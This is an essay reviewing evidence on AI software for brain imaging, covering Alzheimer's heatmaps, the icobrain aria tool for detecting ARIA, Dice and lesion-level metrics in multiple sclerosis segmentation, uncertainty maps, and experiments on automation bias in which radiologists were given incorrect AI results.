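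Both studies made the percentiles look more informative than they would be in a memory clinic. Every abnormal scan came from someone with one of two diseases, so a small hippocampus was strong evidence. A clinic also sees people with depression, small strokes, several diseases at once, or no disease at all. Both studies also measured diagnosis rather than whether readers caught errors. To learn whether readers notice a bad outline, researchers would have to include some bad outlines and count how many the readers reject.

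### Heatmaps from Alzheimer's classifiers

A classifier learns directly from scans of people with and without Alzheimer's disease, rather than from the measurements. Alzheimer's shrinks the brain in a well-known pattern, which researchers can compare with the classifier's heatmap.

In *Deep neural network heatmaps capture Alzheimer's disease patterns reported in a large meta-analysis of neuroimaging studies*, Wang, Honnorat and colleagues (2023) computed heatmaps in three ways and measured their overlap with a map that combined 77 earlier studies of tissue loss in other patients. All three methods highlighted areas on the combined map, and integrated gradients matched it best.

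That is a better test than judging by eye, but it measures how plausible a heatmap looks, not how faithfully it shows what the model used. The combined map also describes an average patient, so a heatmap that always highlighted the average pattern would score well but be useless for a patient whose disease is unusual.

*Improving 3D convolutional neural network comprehensibility via interactive visualization of relevance maps* (Dyrba, Hanzig and colleagues, 2021) looked at heatmaps for individual people. Its method traces the network's output backwards and divides it among the voxels. The smaller a person's hippocampus, the more of the output the method assigned to it, with a correlation of about −0.86. This is reassuring about the network, but it is unclear what the heatmap adds for clinicians, who could get much of the same information from the volume of the hippocampus and could check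 the outline used to measure it.

Other networks rely on features outside the brain. Tinauer, Heber and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable brain disease classification and relevance-guided deep learning*, trained classifiers on scans from 128 patients and 290 controls and found that these features were crucial to the result. They then trained a network with a penalty for using them, and it was more accurate. Here the heatmaps did expose an error, but to developers, who were looking at many scans and could retrain the network.

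A heatmap can also be too spread out to give a radiologist a particular place to check. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Imaging Dementia* (Aljuhani, Ashraf and Edison, 2024) describes a network, developed on PET scans from 1,002 patients, that predicted Alzheimer's disease an average of more than six years before the final diagnosis. The network drew on the whole brain, so a heatmap of its prediction could have this problem.

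The same review suggests that the regions highlighted by another classifier could help clinicians diagnose the disease early, but this is still unproven. Wang, Dyrba, Tinauer and their colleagues tested heatmaps against anatomy or network performance, and none measured whether clinicians made better decisions with the heatmaps than without them.

### Why a missed side effect matters

Lecanemab and donanemab are antibodies that help clear amyloid from the brain. Amyloid also builds up in the walls of blood vessels. The leading explanation for amyloid-related imaging abnormalities (ARIA) is that these vessels leak as the drugs act on this amyloid. Leaking fluid causes ARIA-E, which is bright on FLAIR. Leaking blood causes ARIA-H, which includes microbleeds (tiny dark dots) and superficial siderosis (a dark line of blood residue along the brain's surface).

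ARIA is common. In the main trials, according to Christodoulou and colleagues, 12.6% of patients on lecanemab had ARIA-E and 16.0% had ARIA-H. On donanemab, 24% had ARIA-E and 31% had ARIA-H. Rates in ordinary care are similar. *Anti-Amyloid Monoclonal Antibodies in Early Alzheimer Disease*, a review from September 2026, cites a clinic at Washington University where 42 of 194 patients on lecanemab (22%) developed ARIA. Eleven of the 42 had symptoms, which were severe in two, and nobody died. At Duke University, nearly one in four of 230 patients developed ARIA, according to HealthDay's *Real-World ARIA Incidence With Lecanemab Aligns With Clinical Trial Findings* (2026).

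Most patients with ARIA feel nothing, so doctors depend on repeated scans to find it. The recommendations for donanemab include an MRI before the second, third, fourth and seventh doses. If the radiologist misses ARIA on one of these scans, the patient may get another dose of the drug that is causing the leak.

The radiologist must also grade it. *Amyloid-Related Imaging Abnormalities with Emerging Alzheimer Disease Therapeutics* (2022) explains that doctors use the grade, together with the patient's symptoms, to decide whether dosing can continue. The grades in US prescribing information are:

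| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA-E | One area under 5 cm | One area of 5 to 10 cm, or several, each under 10 cm | Any area over 10 cm |
| New microbleeds | 1 to 4 | 5 to 9 | 10 or more |
| New areas of superficial siderosis | 1 | 2 | More than 2 |

One false mark can change a patient's ARIA-H grade. A patient with four real microbleeds has mild ARIA-H, but if the software counts a speck of noise as a fifth, the grade rises to moderate. That could lead to a needless pause in treatment, which is less dangerous than missing a severe case but means the patient loses time on a drug that works best early.

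### Sixteen radiologists and 199 pairs of scans

In November 2024 the FDA cleared icobrain aria, a program from the Belgian company icometrix, to help radiologists find and grade ARIA. It compares the scan from before treatment with a later one. The swelling is visible on FLAIR images and the bleeding on T2*-GRE images, where blood residue is dark. U-Nets segment both, and the software uses the resulting masks to grade the ARIA.

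It also colours the changes. On the FLAIR overlay, new or growing ARIA-E is orange and stable ARIA-E is green. On the other overlay, new microbleeds are red and new siderosis is orange, so a reader has to know which overlay is open to interpret orange.

The main evidence comes from *Artificial Intelligence Assistive Software Tool for Automated Detection and Quantification* (2024). Sixteen US radiologists, only two of them specialist neuroradiologists, read 199 pairs of scans with and without the program. The patients had taken part in trials of aducanumab, an earlier antibody. Three experts set the reference standard.

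The specificity figures are in the company's own summary of the study, which the FDA (2024) published with its clearance letter:

| | Radiologists alone | Radiologists with software | Software alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA-E sensitivity (123 cases) | 70.9% | 86.5% | 94.3% |
| ARIA-E specificity (76 cases) | 91.7% | 83.0% | 67.1% |
| ARIA-H sensitivity (120 cases) | 68.7% | 79.0% | 86.7% |
| ARIA-H specificity (79 cases) | 82.8% | 80.3% | 65.8% |

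For ARIA-E, the average radiologist found 106 of the 123 cases, up from 87, but false alarms among the other 76 cases roughly doubled, from about 6 to about 13. For ARIA-H, the average radiologist found 12 more cases and raised two more false alarms, a much better ratio.

*Validation of Icobrain Aria* (Sima, Phan and colleagues, 2024) breaks down the same study by severity. Sensitivity rose most for mild ARIA-E, from 47.2% to 70.2%. But Christodoulou and colleagues say the recommendations advise pausing or stopping treatment for ARIA that causes symptoms or is severe, so a mild case without symptoms may lead only to closer monitoring. The smaller rise for moderate or severe ARIA-E, from 83.7% to 95.3%, probably matters more. The radiologists missed about one such case in six without the software and about one in 21 with it.

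The people who ran the study had a financial stake in its results. icometrix sells the program, and its chief technology officer, Dirk Smeets, is the senior author of the main paper. Several of his co-authors worked for Biogen, which developed aducanumab and is one of the companies behind lecanemab. The American Academy of Neurology's *Disclosures for "Validation of Icobrain Aria"* (2024) shows that every author of the severity analysis had received payment from icometrix or Biogen. These ties are a good reason to want an independent repeat, though they don't make the figures wrong. The design is also stronger than that of most studies in multiple sclerosis because the same readers read the same cases both ways.

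### Did the radiologists override correct marks?

The company's summary concludes that automation bias poses "little to no risk" to patients' health, but the figures don't establish this. With the software, the radiologists' answers moved closer to its own, and they both found more real ARIA-E and reported more that wasn't there. They may have sometimes accepted false marks, or they may just have become more willing to report faint changes anywhere on the scan. Distinguishing between these explanations would require knowing whether the extra false alarms were at the places the software had marked.

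The software wrongly reported ARIA-E in 25 of the 76 cases without it, and the average radiologist using it did so in 13. So the average radiologist rejected the software's answer in at least 12 of those 25 cases. That is a useful share of the errors, but well below the share in the multiple sclerosis study, where two readers rejected nearly all the false marks.

The radiologists also rejected correct answers. The software recognised 116 of the 123 real cases of ARIA-E, while the average radiologist using it reported 106. The software missed only seven cases, so at least about ten of that radiologist's 17 or so misses were cases the software had recognised. The same calculation for ARIA-H gives at least nine such misses.

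These figures are per patient, not per mark. The software found only 69.1% of the individual areas of ARIA-E and made 0.7 false marks per patient. In some patients, it may have been right that ARIA-E was present but marked the wrong place. A radiologist who rejected that mark would have been right to do so, but would have missed the patient's ARIA-E.

A follow-up on grading points the same way. Liseune, Magalhães and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the impact of automated assistive automated detection and severity grading software*, used the same cases and measured how closely each set of grades agreed with the experts', where higher is better:

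| | Radiologists alone | Radiologists with software | Software alone | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA-E | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.853 | 0.878 |
| Microbleeds | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.805 | 0.821 |
| Superficial siderosis | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.745 | 0.771 |

A radiologist who copied every grade from the software would have scored 0.853 for ARIA-E. The radiologists averaged 0.83, so they must have changed some grades, and on balance their changes moved them further from the experts' grades. This alone does not show that they should have trusted the software more.

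The gap is small, and the software's 95% confidence interval (0.816 to 0.889) includes 0.83, so I wouldn't draw a firm conclusion from the gap. The same order appears for all three types of ARIA, but the results come from the same readers and patients, so they aren't three independent confirmations.

The comparison may also favour the software. It learned from outlines by neuroradiologists who had read ARIA scans in drug trials, and the reference experts had the same background. It could have learned their habits, such as where to end a measurement or when to count a faint dot as a microbleed. A radiologist who measures 5.2 cm where the experts measured 4.8 cm will call the case moderate instead of mild and so disagree with them, but it's hard to blame that on the radiologist ignoring the software.

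The radiologists' changes seem to have helped with a different task, detecting ARIA-E. Radiologists with the software scored 0.873 on the scale from 0.5 to 1, compared with 0.838 for the software alone, because they removed many of its false alarms. For superficial siderosis, they scored lower than the software alone, 0.784 against 0.816. So there is evidence that radiologists override correct output, but also that letting them override the software is worthwhile. Comparing each radiologist's grades before and after seeing the software's answer would show which changes did harm. Everyone who wrote the follow-up works at icometrix, so the company presumably has much of this information.

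### False alarms outside the study

Cases with ARIA were heavily over-represented in the study. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, reports that only 40 of the 199 patients had neither type of ARIA. At the Washington University clinic, 15% of patients developed ARIA-E. With three monitoring scans per patient, that is about 5% of scans.

At that rate, 50 of 1,000 scans would show ARIA-E. If the study's figures held, radiologists working alone would find about 35 of them and raise 79 false alarms. With the software, they would find about 43 (eight more) and raise 162 false alarms (83 more). The share of positive reports that were correct would fall from 31% to 21%.

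This is probably too pessimistic. Radiologists who expect ARIA in most cases are likely to report it more freely than those who rarely see it. But the direction of the effect seems to hold in practice. In *AI-Assisted Detection of Amyloid-related Imaging Abnormalities (ARIA)*, Petrella, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe Duke's early quality checks of an FDA-cleared program. The program improved the detection of subtle ARIA-E and ARIA-H but reduced specificity. They propose that hospitals first standardise how they scan, then have an expert interpret the images and review the AI's overlay.

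Software from Siemens Healthineers also raised many false alarms when it worked alone. Xie, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Monitoring of ARIA‐H in Real‐World Patients Receiving Anti‐Amyloid Therapy*, ran it on 124 follow-up scans from 49 patients at the University of Pennsylvania. It detected 14 of 15 cases of ARIA-H but flagged 42 of the 109 scans without it, so only a quarter of its flags were correct.

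The reason may be the program's method, which is to count the microbleeds on each scan and flag any increase. An old microbleed that it missed on the first scan can therefore look new on the second. Multiple sclerosis software that segments the two scans separately has the same problem.

The team sees the program mainly as a way to identify low-risk scans, since 67 of the 68 it left unflagged were free of ARIA-H. But 88% of all the scans were free of it, and with only 15 cases, one of which the program missed, chance could have had a large effect on the result.

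The scanning method could also change the results. The Siemens program uses SWI, a type of image that is generally more sensitive to blood than T2*-GRE. According to a comment from Massachusetts General Hospital in Alzforum's *AI to Spot ARIA?*, icobrain aria was trained mainly on GRE images, and SWI shows ARIA-H earlier in some patients. A hospital that switched to SWI might see more microbleeds in the same brain, which would make grades based on counts hard to compare. Vijay Ramanan of the Mayo Clinic reserved judgement on icobrain aria because scanners, image types and readers vary in practice. Steve Salloway of Butler Hospital, who has consulted for icometrix, was more enthusiastic.

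### Subtraction images, without AI

An older technique also highlights changes without a lesion detector. A computer aligns two scans and subtracts one from the other, so unchanged tissue cancels out and anything new stands out against a flat background.

*The value of subtraction MRI in detection of amyloid-related imaging abnormalities* (Martens, Bechten and colleagues, 2017) tested whether subtraction images help radiologists detect ARIA-E, using scans from 75 patients, 29 of whom had it. Five experienced neuroradiologists first read only the FLAIR scans, then read them again a year later with subtraction images as well. Sensitivity barely changed, from 95.9% to 96.6%, while specificity fell from 99.1% to 97.0%.

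The paper's discussion says that false positives rose from 2 to 13, but its results give 2 false positive readings without subtraction and 7 with it, out of 230. The counts in the results match the published specificities exactly, while 13 false positives would give a specificity of 94.3%. The false positives came from five patients with subtraction and two without it.

Much of the trouble came from the images, which had slices 5 mm thick. Even a slight difference in head angle left bright and dark edges after subtraction, and some of these resembled ARIA-E. The readers judged 19 of the 75 subtraction images to be of insufficient quality, but found 16 others highly beneficial. Some of the false positives may also have been real ARIA-E, since the experts who set the reference standard hadn't used subtraction.

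The numbers are small, but they suggest another explanation for the drop in specificity with icobrain aria. The 2017 readers had no AI verdict to defer to, and they still reported more changes that weren't there. Anything that makes a faint difference easier to see will probably cause some extra false alarms. The 2017 readers also had almost nothing to gain, because they were trained specialists who already found nearly every case, whereas the radiologists in the 2024 study were missing almost three in ten, so their extra false alarms came with better detection.

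## Checking that the marked regions are accurate

Research papers usually summarise the accuracy of a mask with the Dice score, which measures how well it overlaps an expert's mask:

Dice = 2 × |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

Here |A| is the size of the software's mask, |B| is the size of the expert's, and |A ∩ B| is the size of their overlap. Identical masks score 1, and masks that share no voxels score 0.

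Suppose a patient with multiple sclerosis has 20,000 mm³ of lesions, and the software's mask is perfect except that it leaves out one new lesion of 30 mm³. The software's mask and the correct mask share 19,970 mm³, so Dice is 2 × 19,970 / (19,970 + 20,000) = 0.9992. The score is almost perfect even though the neurologist ordered the scan to look for new lesions and the software missed the only one.

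*Component-Adaptive and Lesion-Level Supervision for Improved Small Structure Segmentation in Brain MRI* (Luu, Pavlovskiy and Tuchinov, 2026) compares two versions of the same network, trained in different ways, on a scan with 59 lesions. One version found about 11 more lesions than the other, but both had a Dice score of 0.85.

Dice also depends on lesion size. If the software marks a 3 mm cubic lesion with the correct shape but 1 mm too far to one side, 18 of the marked region's 27 voxels overlap the lesion and Dice is 0.67. The same 1 mm error on a 20 mm cube gives 0.95. A program tested on patients with large lesions therefore tends to score higher than one that makes errors of the same size on patients with small lesions.

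The invented grid near the start, with one six-voxel lesion, one faint lesion and one artefact, gives these results:

| Threshold | Dice | Lesions found (of 2) | False marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.80 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.55 | 1 | 0 |

The 0.5 setting gets a higher Dice score than the 0.7 setting because it marks more of the larger lesion. But both settings find the same lesion, and only 0.5 adds a false mark.

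### Counting lesions instead of voxels

Lesion-level sensitivity is the share of real lesions that the software marks. The number of false marks per scan shows how many marks a radiologist will have to reject. Both figures depend on the rule for deciding whether a mark matches a lesion.

Luu and colleagues count a lesion as found if it shares even one voxel with a mark. If a single 90-voxel mark covers two 30-voxel lesions and the healthy tissue between them, then by this rule the software has found both lesions and made no false marks.

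*Rethinking Evaluation of Multiple Sclerosis (MS) Lesion Segmentation Models* (Basit, Rashid and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule. Each mark can match only one lesion, and the voxels they share must be more than 35% of the voxels the two cover together. Here the figure is 30/90, or 33%, for each lesion, so by this rule the software has missed both lesions and made one false mark.

Some rules set different overlap thresholds for false marks and missed lesions. Molchanova, Raina and colleagues (2023), in *Structural-Based Uncertainty in Deep Learning Across Anatomical Scales*, require 25% overlap, measured in the same way, for a correct mark, but they count a lesion as missed only if no mark touches it. If a mark covers 20 voxels of a 100-voxel lesion and nothing else, they therefore count the mark as false but don't count the lesion as missed.

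On real scans, Luu and colleagues' network with standard training found 77.9% of small lesions (up to 150 mm³) when one shared voxel counted as a detection, but only 67.9% when the mark had to cover at least half of the lesion. One shared voxel is arguably enough for a tool that only prompts a radiologist to look, because the radiologist can see the rest of the lesion on the scan, but it is far too lenient for a tool that measures lesion growth.

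The paper by Basit and colleagues, from May 2026, is a critique of how researchers evaluate multiple sclerosis software. Its main complaint is that most papers report results for whole scans, although neurologists need to know about individual lesions. The team tested five programs on 46 cases from two public datasets, MSSEG-1 and MSLesSeg, and grouped the results by lesion size. The table shows lesion-level sensitivity for LST-AI and for nnU-Net, a widely used U-Net program that configures itself for each dataset:

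| Lesion size | nnU-Net, MSSEG-1 | nnU-Net, MSLesSeg | LST-AI, MSSEG-1 | LST-AI, MSLesSeg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 mm³ | 10% | 5% | 9% | 0% |
| 10 to 100 mm³ | 61% | 54% | 45% | 41% |
| 100 to 400 mm³ | 75% | 77% | 38% | 59% |
| Over 400 mm³ | 82% | 88% | 49% | 77% |

The first row is less alarming than it looks because some of those lesions are too small to matter in practice. Under current recommendations, a multiple sclerosis lesion should generally be at least 3 mm across. The second row is more worrying because it includes many lesions that a radiologist would count.

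LST-AI's developers reported that it found more than 75% of lesions between 10 and 100 mm³, compared with 41% to 45% here. The scans were different, and the strict matching rule may also have lowered the later figures. Large lesions often merge, and under that rule, if the software draws one region where the experts drew three, at most one of the three can count as found. A buyer comparing two products needs to know the matching rule as well as the percentages.

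### Why networks miss small lesions

Luu and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in April 2026, blame the way developers train the networks. Standard training adds up the errors voxel by voxel, so a lesion's influence is proportional to its volume. In the scan with 59 lesions, one lesion of 13 voxels made up 0.07% of the lesion tissue, so the network could miss it with almost no increase in the training error.

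The main remedy is an extra penalty for each lesion, equal to −ln(s), where s is the highest score the network gives any voxel in the lesion. The penalty is 4.6 when s is 0.01 and 0.1 when s is 0.9, regardless of the lesion's size. The method also includes a second term that gives large and small lesions similar weight, but this term had no measurable effect on its own.

| | Standard training | With the added terms |
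|---|---|---|
| Dice | 0.780 | 0.783 |
| Small lesions found | 79.6% | 87.3% |
| Lesions missed per scan | 4.95 | 2.57 |
| False marks per scan | 5.4 | 20.3 |

These versions have similar Dice scores, but a radiologist would notice the difference at once, because one makes almost four times as many false marks as the other and misses about half as many lesions.

Most of the extra false marks were tiny. After the researchers deleted every mark smaller than 20 voxels, the new version made 3.3 false marks per scan and still found 84.5% of all lesions, slightly more than the unfiltered standard version. The test set had only 12 scans from six patients, but the gain in sensitivity also appeared in 47 other patients.

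On a second dataset with smaller voxels, the new version made about 150 false marks per scan before filtering, compared with 14 to 19 for older training methods. A five-voxel filter that worked well on the first dataset was not enough on the second, so a hospital can't assume that a published filter setting will suit its own scans.

### Do clinicians agree with the Dice score?

An experiment published in 2024 compared Dice with clinicians' opinions of tumour outlines. Eight US specialists took part, and four of them rated an AI's outline on each of 60 scans. The scans came from patients who had had a biopsy or partial removal of a glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. The four possible ratings ranged from "not acceptable" to "acceptable without changes".

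The researchers compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 0 when two rankings are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly. Tau was only 0.23 between Dice and the average rating. A measure based on the distance between the AI's outline and the expert's matched the ratings more closely, at 0.51. Perhaps clinicians are more bothered by an outline that is far from the tumour in one place than by small errors all the way round, which can reduce the overlap just as much.

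The specialists also disagreed with each other, so no score could have matched all of them closely. Their agreement was 0.34 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, partly because they set different thresholds between "acceptable" and "needs minor changes."

The same researchers surveyed 180 papers on brain-tumour segmentation from 2017 to 2022. Dice appeared in 170 of them, but only five included clinicians' assessments of the outlines. Practice may have improved since then.

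### When the reference standard is uncertain

Experts draw different outlines of the same lesions. In three of the multiple sclerosis datasets that Molchanova and colleagues used, the Dice scores between experts were 0.63, 0.71 and 0.78. A program that scores about 0.75 may therefore be as close to the reference as another expert. A later version that scores 0.80 may be more accurate, or it may just have learned the experts' habits, as with icobrain aria.

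Drawing outlines by hand is slow, so developers often ask experts to correct a computer's draft instead, as LST-AI's developers did. The best evidence on how a draft affects experts comes from prostate CT scans, where blurred boundaries pose a similar problem. In *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning*, Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues (2025) asked two experienced oncologists to outline patients' prostates by hand and, two months later, to correct an AI's outlines of the same prostates. A panel of three specialists then agreed on a reference outline.

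| Dice score for the prostate | Drawn by hand | AI outline corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Oncologist 1 compared with oncologist 2 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Oncologist 1 compared with the panel | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Oncologist 2 compared with the panel | 0.83 | 0.80 |

When the oncologists started from the AI's outline, their outlines agreed more with each other but less with the panel's. The AI's uncorrected outline scored 0.74 against the panel's, and the oncologists' corrections improved it, but not to the level of the outlines they drew by hand. For the bladder and the tops of the thigh bones, which have clearer edges, the corrected outlines were generally at least as good as the hand-drawn ones.

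Arjmandi and colleagues suggest automation bias as one explanation. Another is that the oncologists saw the remaining errors and judged them too small to matter. Either way, an AI will look more accurate than it is if researchers score it against corrected versions of its own outlines.

In *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, Guberina, Khouya and colleagues similarly found that the accuracy of doctor-checked outlines in bladder cancer depended strongly on the AI's starting outline. Experts can also agree closely because they remember the scans. The review *Inter-observer variability in radiotherapy contouring with the use of autocontouring software* reports that several studies reused the same scans after one week to one month.

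The effect may be worse for small brain lesions. An expert can at least see a badly drawn prostate outline, but a draft that omits a lesion has no outline there to correct. If the expert also overlooks the lesion, it will be missing from the reference standard, as could have happened in the comparison of Pixyl and Jazz. For test scans, it is safer for experts to finish their outlines before seeing any AI output.

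A different reference standard can change a study's conclusion. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, November 2026) reported an experiment in which 51 Hungarian secondary-school students judged whether 50 knee X-rays showed arthritis. Each student did the task with and without an AI, in random order and at least four weeks apart. The AI gave an answer, a confidence score and a Grad-CAM heatmap only after the student had made a first judgement. The researchers chose the images so that the AI would be wrong on 15 of the 50.

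The AI raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% when their answers were scored against the labels that came with the X-rays. A radiologist and two trainees then graded the images independently and decided that 23 of the 50 were too borderline to call. On the other 27, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, but this increase was not statistically significant in the main analysis.

The difference came mostly from leaving out the borderline images, not from changing labels. The gain was also small when the researchers scored the 27 clear images by the original labels. The AI had learned from labels in the same public collection, so on borderline images it tended to steer students towards the collection's answer, and matching that answer counted as an improvement.

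The new panel isn't necessarily closer to the truth, because its members often disagreed (kappa 0.18 for the exact grade). The study involved teenagers and yes-or-no answers, so it can't show how radiologists respond to a lesion mask. Still, it is a reason to check where a reader study's reference answers came from before believing its results, and to ask for separate results on borderline cases.

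### Flagging doubtful regions

No reference standard exists for a new patient, but software can estimate which of its marks are doubtful by marking the same scan several times and measuring how much the results differ.

One way to estimate uncertainty is to run a single network many times, switching off a different random part of it each time. In an early example, *Exploring Uncertainty Measures in Deep Networks for Multiple Sclerosis Lesion Detection* (2018), filtering out the most uncertain lesions made detection much more accurate for small lesions, which were 40% of the dataset. But this filter, like one based on size, can also delete real lesions, so it is safer to show the mark with a warning.

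Molchanova and colleagues instead trained several networks of the same design from different random starting points. They measured disagreement at three levels.

For a single voxel, a measure called mutual information can separate ambiguity in the image from disagreement between networks. It is the uncertainty of the average score minus the average uncertainty of the individual networks. Suppose four networks all give a voxel a score of 0.5. Each network is uncertain, but the scores agree, so the mutual information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. If two networks give 0.95 and two give 0.05, the average is still 0.5, but each network is confident and the scores conflict, so the mutual information is 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits.

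For a whole lesion, the program compares the final mark with the region that each network drew on its own:

lesion uncertainty = 1 − (average overlap between the final mark and each network's region)

Overlap is the number of voxels two regions share divided by the number that either region covers, and uncertainty is one minus the average overlap. If five networks each draw a region with an overlap of 0.8, the uncertainty is 0.2. If two of the five draw nothing there, the average overlap falls to 0.48 and the uncertainty rises to 0.52.

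The score for a whole scan uses the same formula with all the marked lesions taken together, so it shares the weakness of Dice. In the earlier example of the patient with 20,000 mm³ of lesions, if five networks agree perfectly except that one misses the new 30 mm³ lesion, the uncertainty is 0.2 for that lesion but only 0.0003 for the scan. A scan-level score therefore barely changes when a single small lesion is doubtful, though it can show that the software has failed across the whole brain, as MELD's quality control can.

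Molchanova and colleagues tested these measures by replacing parts of the output with the correct answers, starting with the most uncertain, and recording how quickly accuracy improved. With a good measure, correcting a few uncertain parts removes many of the errors. The data came from 444 patients, 110 of whom had similar-looking damage from diseased blood vessels instead of multiple sclerosis. For lesions and whole scans, comparing the regions the networks marked exposed errors better than averaging the uncertainty of individual voxels.

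One likely reason is that voxel uncertainty is highest at the edges of lesions. In a lesion 3 mm wide, 26 of the 27 voxels are on the surface, so its average uncertainty can be high even when every network has found the lesion.

A warning is more useful if the radiologist can see what might have caused it. *Interpretability of Uncertainty* (2024) found that uncertainty about multiple sclerosis lesions in the cortex was higher for long or spiky lesions and lower for those with very bright voxels. Together with the quality of the software's outline, such features explained about two-thirds of the variation in uncertainty. A radiologist might find the rest hard to understand.

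### Errors that raise no flag

The software can't calculate a lesion-level uncertainty score for a lesion it hasn't marked, as Molchanova and colleagues acknowledge. A voxel-by-voxel uncertainty map can reveal an unmarked lesion, but only if some of the networks respond to it.

Networks often give every voxel in a tiny lesion a very low score. Luu and colleagues recorded the highest score that each network gave to any voxel in a lesion. With standard training, this score was below 0.1 for 82% of lesions up to 10 mm³. Very few of these lesions had top scores between 0.1 and the threshold of 0.5, so lowering the threshold would have recovered hardly any. Even with the added training terms, 47% of these tiny lesions got almost no response.

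For example, the 13-voxel lesion in the scan with 59 lesions is clearly visible on FLAIR, but all 15 networks trained by the older methods gave it a score of 0.01 or less. An uncertainty map would have shown this spot as healthy with high confidence. Running more networks wouldn't necessarily help, because networks trained on the same examples in the same way tend to miss the same lesions. For the same reason, they can all mistake the same artefact for a lesion, and the false mark will then look certain.

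Uncertainty maps can also change where clinicians check. In *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to auto-segmentation* (2025), four oncologists corrected an AI's outlines on prostate scans with and without an uncertainty map. With the map, three worked one to two minutes faster per patient, and the oncologists tended to leave the outline alone where the map showed little uncertainty. This saves time if the AI is right, but makes errors in those areas more likely to go uncorrected.

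## Whether highlighted regions help clinicians catch the AI's errors

Radiologists often become more accurate when they use AI, but this can happen without their catching any of its errors. Suppose an AI is right on 90 of 100 scans and a radiologist working alone is right on 80. If the radiologist copies the AI's answer every time, accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, yet the radiologist catches none of the ten errors. The radiologist might have read several of those ten scans correctly without the AI, and the overall accuracy doesn't show that loss.

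A fair test needs cases that the AI gets wrong and clinicians' readings of the same cases without AI. Good programs make few errors, so researchers either collect cases that a real program got wrong or make up the AI's answers. The best experiments of this kind use chest X-rays and mammograms, and some of their results may not apply to brain scans.

A brain MRI can have hundreds of slices, while a chest X-ray is one or two pictures. Searching the unmarked tissue therefore takes much longer on an MRI, and readers are probably more tempted to look only at the marks. But a radiologist following multiple sclerosis can compare each mark with last year's scan, and two readers rejected nearly all of one program's 61 false marks this way. The readers in the X-ray experiments mostly had only one examination to go on. They also judged the image as a whole, whereas brain software often produces a count,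 a volume or a grade. For these reasons, the direction of the X-ray results is a better guide to brain imaging than the exact percentages.

### Chest X-rays with planted errors

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays on four occasions, at least a month apart. Half of the X-rays showed lung cancer, and the radiologists decided each time whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. They were told they were evaluating several AI programs, but there was no AI. One of the researchers chose the supposed AI answers and made 12 of them wrong, calling four cancers "normal" and eight healthy chests "abnormal". The researchers excluded one radiologist who hadn't fully believed the story, so the results come from five.

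The first session had no AI. In two later sessions, the radiologists saw only the AI's verdict. The researchers said in one of these sessions that the verdict would stay on file, and in the other that it wouldn't. In the last session, the verdict again stayed on file, and a box surrounded the suspicious area whenever the verdict was "abnormal".

| | No AI | Verdict on file | Verdict not on file | Verdict on file, with boxes |
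|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed when the AI's answer was "normal" (4 images) | 2.7% | 33.0% | 26.7% | 20.7% |
| Needless CTs when the AI's answer was "abnormal" (8 images) | 51.4% | 86.0% | 80.5% | 80.5% |

The AI's wrong answers misled the radiologists, who missed almost none of the four cancers on their own but 33.0% of them when the AI's answer was "normal". They missed fewer in the session with boxes, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.04) that the paper counts as a benefit of boxes. But boxes appeared only on images that the AI called abnormal, so none of these four images had one, and the improvement can't have come from a highlight on the cancer.

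Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved the radiologists effort on other images and left them more attention for these four. That could be true, but practice might have had the same effect, because the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists were reading the same X-rays for the fourth time. The drop from 33.0% to 20.7% also amounts to only two or three of 20 readings, since five radiologists read four images each.

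The box did appear on the eight healthy chests, around tissue with no cancer. With the box, the rate of needless CTs was 5.5 percentage points lower than without it, or about two readings in 40, which could easily be chance. Leaving the AI's verdict out of the record lowered the rate by the same amount. Even with the box, the radiologists asked for a CT far more often than they had without AI, although with so few readings that difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052).

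So a false mark can mislead people even though they can see exactly what it covers. The choice of question probably contributed, because a radiologist who can't rule out a faint shadow risks little by asking for another scan, and a box around the shadow makes it harder to dismiss.

### Missed cancers on mammograms

*Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) tested whether missing marks mislead readers. It used R2 ImageChecker, a program that predated modern AI and marked possible cancers. The researchers chose 60 cases, 30 with cancer, so that the program had correctly marked only ten of the cancers. Twenty readers saw the cases with the marks, and 19 others saw them without. The table gives the share of readings in which the reader correctly called the woman back for more tests.

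| | With the program's marks | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer marked (10 cases) | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer unmarked, marks elsewhere (11 cases) | 53% | 66% |
| No marks at all (9 cases) | 21% | 46% |

In the top row, the readers with marks did worse even when the marks were right, which suggests that they were generally more reluctant to call women back. That difference could be due to chance, but the researchers hadn't assigned readers to the groups at random, so a difference in caution may explain part of the other gaps too. It probably doesn't explain all of them, because the gap was nearly three times as large when the image had no marks. That larger gap remained, at 33% against 54%, after the researchers set aside six cancers that were probably invisible on any mammogram.

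Alberdi and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that some readers may have stopped searching early when they saw no marks. The program put about two marks on an average case, and most readers had learned that many were false, so an image without any was unusual and usually showed a healthy breast. The second is that other readers may have seen the cancer but decided it was harmless because the program hadn't marked it. These readers would have been using the marks as a diagnosis, although the program's makers intended them only as prompts to look.

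The readers also didn't seem to notice how badly the program performed. It missed two-thirds of the cancers, compared with about a third in the earlier trial where they had used it. Of the ten readers who answered a questionnaire afterwards, four thought the program had missed the same share as before, and five found the marks more useful because fewer of them were distracting.

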